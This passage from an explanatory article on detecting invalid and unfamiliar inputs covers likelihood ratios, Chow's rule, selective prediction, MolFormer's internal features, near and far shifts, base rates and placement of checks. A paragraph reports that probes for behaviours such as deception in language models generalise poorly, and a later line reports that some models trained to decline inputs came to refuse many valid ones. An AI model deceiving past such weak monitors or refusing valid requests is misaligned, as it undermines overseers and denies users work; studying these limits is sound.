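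Later methods therefore often use a ratio of two likelihoods. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) compares a text's probability under a fine-tuned language model with its probability under the pretrained original, using the latter as a proxy for *p*(*x* | OOD). The paper reports that this works surprisingly well and needs no extra training. But the method needs a model fine-tuned for a narrower domain, which a general chat assistant doesn't have. Plain likelihood is still unreliable. Li and colleagues found that it also failed with a diffusion transformer, a newer type of image generator.

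### Chow's rule

A system can also decide from its confidence in the output. Chow's rule, which comes from early work on character recognition, is to decline when the expected cost of answering exceeds the cost of declining. Let a wrong answer cost *e*, declining cost *d* and a right answer cost nothing. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the system should give it only when

(1 − *p*)*e* < *d*, which means *p* > 1 − *d*/*e*.

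If a wrong diagnosis is 20 times as bad as a referral to a specialist, the threshold is 0.95. Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring method that expresses the same rule in points. When *p* is accurate, no other rule has a lower expected loss.

In selective prediction, a system answers only some inputs and must balance its accuracy on those against the share it answers. *Reject Illegal Inputs with Generative Classifier Derived from Any Discriminative Classifier* (Wang, 2020) added a reject option to a CIFAR-10 classifier, rejecting images when the classifier's raw scores were atypical of the class it had chosen. Rejecting 4.2% of clean test images raised accuracy on the rest from 95.2% to 97.8%. The system also rejected 98.5% of the SVHN house-number images, on which Glow had failed.

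On corrupted images, accuracy rose from 72.4% overall to 93.5% on the images the system accepted, but it rejected 48.7% of them. The published rates imply that the classifier would have labelled about half of the rejected images correctly.

### Confidence outside the support

Chow's rule needs an accurate *p*, and training gives no reason to expect *p* to be accurate outside the support. A classifier's probabilities cover only the classes it was trained on and must add up to one. Li and colleagues describe a cat–dog classifier given a picture of an aeroplane. If the aeroplane has a feature that separates dogs from cats, the classifier might assign "dog" a probability of 0.99. With the costs above, the expected cost of answering appears to be 0.2, well below the cost of declining, but the actual cost is 20. The high pLDDT scores for random protein sequences would cause the same error.

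The rule can still work on unfamiliar inputs if the model reverts to the overall frequencies, because its confidence then falls. Li and colleagues' measurements suggest that this often doesn't happen. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the 14 image classifiers they tested also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones. In a similar test, a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another accepted more than 90% of the examples from two other data sets. However, one of those data sets, SNLI, poses the same task with different sentences, so accepting its examples is arguably not a mistake.

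Confidence can also be low for valid inputs. Many photographs in ImageNet, a standard set of labelled images, show several objects, so a classifier is rightly unsure which one to name. The AUC for separating these photographs from unfamiliar images was only about 0.6.

Li and colleagues also tried several common remedies:

- Training a classifier to be unsure about a set of outliers improved detection on most benchmarks. It also cut accuracy by more than 10% on images that were merely altered.
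- Adding an "anything else" class worked only for things like the examples in it. A classifier for keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", put bottles and cans in that class but not hamsters or mice.
- Measuring uncertainty about the model's own weights became less useful with more training data, because that uncertainty shrinks while unfamiliar inputs are as common as before.

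### How MolFormer represents invalid molecules

*What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?* (Kenneth, Adams and colleagues, 2026) examines the internals of MolFormer, a model that turns SMILES strings into vectors that chemists can use to predict properties such as toxicity. MolFormer was trained only on canonical SMILES, the standard spelling a toolkit picks for each molecule. For example, the canonical spelling of ethanol is `CCO`, but `OCC` is equally valid.

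The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, like the one in the Whisper steering study, on five of MolFormer's layers. Each had 3,072 features, of which 128 were active at once. They then altered 20,000 valid strings in two ways. They respelled the molecules, which gave about 100,000 pairs of canonical and non-canonical strings, and they inserted one, two or four errors, which gave about 300,000 pairs of valid and invalid ones. The errors were of five kinds (a lower-case letter marks an atom in an aromatic ring):

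| Error | Valid string | Invalid string |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | `CC(=O)CO` | `=CC(=O)CO` |
| Parentheses | `CC(C)O` | `CCC)O` |
| Rings | `c1ccccc1` | `cccccc1` |
| Aromaticity | `c1ccoc1` | `c1ccoC1` |
| Valence | `CC(=O)CO` | `C=C(=O)CO` |

Kenneth and colleagues compared two strings by taking each feature's highest activation anywhere in each string and measuring the similarity of the resulting lists. By this measure, MolFormer's representation generally changed less when a string was made invalid than when it was rewritten to describe the same molecule in a different order.

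They trace this to features that track position, whose activation rises or falls along the string. Respelling moves the atoms to new positions, while an error leaves most of them in place. They tested this explanation on respelled strings of the same length as the originals. When they overwrote the position features in layers 1, 3 and 6 with their values from the original strings, only one other feature in layer 9 still differed strongly, and none did in layer 12, the last layer. But a respelling can change almost the whole string while an error may change only one symbol, so the result of comparing them partly reflects the size of the edit.

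Syntax errors changed the representation most, and aromaticity errors changed it least up to layer 9. In the early layers, valence errors strongly affected more features than any other kind of error did, probably because they add or change bond symbols. The number of features they strongly affected fell towards the last layer.

One feature in the last layer, number 956, was more active for every kind of invalid string. Kenneth and colleagues suggest that it may detect validity. But it was also more active for respelled strings, so a gate based on it would tend to flag `OCC` along with the invalid strings. It may not separate the groups cleanly either. The researchers counted a feature as strongly affected if its average shifted by at least 0.8 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.8 gives an AUC of only 0.71 if activations are normally distributed.

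The study covered only one model and describes some of its interpretations as preliminary. It did not test whether feature 956 affects any of the properties predicted from MolFormer's vectors.

### A signal that the output does not use

Suppose a layer has two activations, *h*₁ and *h*₂, and the network calculates its output as 3*h*₁. If *h*₂ is 1 for every invalid string and 0 for every valid one, a probe that reads *h*₂ classifies every string correctly, but changing *h*₂ has no effect on the output. Training would connect *h*₂ to the output only if that lowered the loss, and invalid inputs rarely contribute to the loss. The signal can still arise as a by-product, because a stray bond symbol changes the input and therefore the activations.

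The signal is less clear in real models, but Whisper's activations also contain some evidence that a clip will produce invented text, and Whisper writes the text anyway. To find out whether a model uses a signal, researchers have to change the activation and see whether the output changes. A developer who only wants to reject invalid inputs can skip that step and use the probe's output directly.

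Such a gate depends on the examples used to train the probe. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) tested probes for behaviours such as deception on data unlike their training data. On a role-playing set, their AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.71, and at a 1% false-alarm rate they caught 1% to 8% of the cases. One probe had an AUC of 0.80 on a set of maths examples but caught only 1.8% at the same false-alarm rate. These probes weren't trained to detect invalid inputs, but a probe for broken files would probably have similar trouble with new kinds of breakage.

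### Near and far shifts

How well detection works depends heavily on how far the new inputs are from the old ones. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) calls a shift far if the inputs come from a different domain, such as vehicles instead of animals, and near if they are similar but new, such as unseen dog breeds.

*AP-OOD* (2026) tested detectors on Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on a large text collection called the Pile. The table compares the paper's method with perplexity, a measure based on the text's likelihood. The error rate is the share of one group that is misclassified when the threshold classifies 95% of the other group correctly.

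| Unfamiliar text | Perplexity: AUC | Perplexity: error rate | AP-OOD: AUC | AP-OOD: error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 0.992 | 2.9% | 0.991 | 1.5% |
| Covid | 0.895 | 68.6% | 0.918 | 40.3% |
| Clinical | 0.859 | 65.2% | 0.864 | 57.4% |
| 4Chan | 0.651 | 72.7% | 0.880 | 88.3% |
| Reports | 0.483 | 86.9% | 0.681 | 91.5% |

Both methods picked out tweets almost perfectly, but perplexity did slightly worse than guessing on the reports. On 4Chan, the new method had a much higher AUC than perplexity but also a higher error rate at the chosen threshold, so AUC can mislead someone building a gate.

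Detection in images also depends on how far the inputs are from the training data. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested a detector based on its features on pictures of dogs. The AUC was 0.537, because the training task had not required features that separate dogs from cats. Detection improves slowly as models get larger. Even with DINOv2, a very large model trained on internet images, a classifier trained on both familiar and unfamiliar examples could not fully separate the two groups in a near-shift test.

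The CLIP-based gate from the image question-answering tests worked fairly well overall but did no better than guessing when the wrong image was another chest X-ray. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) also found that CLIP-based detectors performed worse when image style or quality changed.

The benchmarks contain errors. *ClusterMine* (2025) cites an estimate that almost 60% of Places, a common set of "unfamiliar" images, overlaps in content with ImageNet. A detector that correctly accepted those images would get a lower score.

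### Unfamiliar but valid, familiar but invalid

As the cubane and aspirin strings showed, unfamiliar and invalid are different things. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, measured how often the two differ. They asked 220 people whether images generated by software to test classifiers were still recognisable as, say, a digit, and compared these judgments with those of two automated validators. Each validator was a network that had learned to compress and rebuild the training images, and it rejected any image it rebuilt badly.

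The validators agreed with people 78% of the time overall, but they did much worse on one set of altered handwritten digits. People judged 75 of those digits valid and 18 invalid. One validator rejected 65 of the valid digits, the other rejected 60, and neither rejected any of the invalid ones. The ordinary training digits all had a black background, so a little background noise was enough to get a readable digit rejected. Some of the invalid images were almost entirely white or black. Such images are easy to reconstruct, which may be why they passed. Glow similarly gave blank images the highest likelihood.

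The validator that rejected 65 valid digits comes from *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2021). In that paper's test, the method wrongly rejected only 0.3% of digits and missed 1.42% of invalid images. But the valid digits were ordinary ones, and the invalid images were pictures of clothing, which the researchers had also used to set the threshold. A false-rejection rate measured on typical inputs is weak evidence of the rate on unusual valid ones.

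On ImageNet, both validators accepted every image, including some that people saw as a meaningless patchwork. Riccio and Tonella explain that a validator trained on varied images learns so many textures and shapes that it can rebuild almost anything. Foundation models are trained on far broader data, so validators trained on that data may also fail to reject invalid inputs.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is useful even when they are valid, because models often answer them badly. In *OODBench* (2026), GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93.1% on familiar images to 58.3% on unfamiliar ones and 41.7% on a harder set. GPT-4o is an old model, but a warning about its reliability on these images would have been worthwhile. A message telling the user that the image was damaged would have been false, because the images were valid.

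### Most of the alarms can be false

Suppose 1% of inputs are invalid, and a gate catches 95% of them while also flagging 5% of the valid ones. Out of 10,000 inputs:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Valid | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

When 1% of inputs are invalid, the gate flags 590 of every 10,000 inputs, and only 95 of those 590, or 16%, are invalid. On a benchmark with equal numbers of valid and invalid inputs, 95% of its flags would be right. To make half the flags right when 1% of inputs are invalid, the developer would have to cut false rejections from 5% of valid inputs to just under 1%.

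This gate is also better than most real detectors. The usual benchmark threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs, so it wrongly rejects the same 5% as this gate. At that threshold, the confidence scores in Li and colleagues' tests caught fewer than 40% of the unfamiliar images. With that detection rate, fewer than 8% of the flagged inputs would be invalid.

Whether 495 needless rejections are too many depends on how harmful each kind of error is, as in Chow's rule. If every invalid input would otherwise cause a silent failure, the gate prevents more harm than it causes when a silent failure is more than 495/95, or about 5.2, times as harmful as a false rejection. That is plausible for a drug dose but less so for a holiday photo. Asking the user to confirm the input, instead of refusing it, makes each false alarm much less harmful.

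A second check on the flagged inputs helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. With the same error rates, it would flag again 90 of the 95 invalid inputs and about 25 of the 495 valid ones, so 78% of the remaining flags would be right. Two scores from the same model are unlikely to be that independent.

### Four places to intervene

Developers can act before the model, in training, inside the model or after the output.

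| Place | What it can catch | What developers need in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model | Broken formats, missing files, impossible values, recordings without speech | Rules for the format, or examples of valid inputs and a threshold |
| In training | Faults like those in the training examples | Examples of each kind of fault with the right response, and access to the weights |
| Inside the model | Faults that change the activations, even if the output looks normal | Labelled valid and invalid inputs, access to the activations, and a new probe for each model |
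| After the output | Impossible or recognisable results, whatever caused them | Rules for the output, such as physical limits or a list of stock phrases |

The best place to start is with exact rules that check inputs before they reach the model. Counting attachments or parsing a SMILES string takes almost no compute, and a correct rule rejects almost no valid inputs. The base-rate problem mainly affects statistical detectors. But rules can't catch errors in meaning, such as a question about a drug that doesn't exist.

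Training can help a model detect some of those faults, since the model can learn to compare a question with its evidence. But the training with blank images taught a model to decline only blank images, and training models to decline a wider range of inputs made some of them refuse many valid ones. Probes are most attractive when the model already represents the fault internally and retraining is impractical.

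Of the four kinds of check, only output checks don't depend on recognising a bad input. They also catch errors on valid inputs, so they are worth having even where bad inputs are rare. They work less well when the output is plausible, as generators' output usually is. If someone attached another patient's X-ray to a general question about the lungs, none of the four would catch the mistake without the patient's records.
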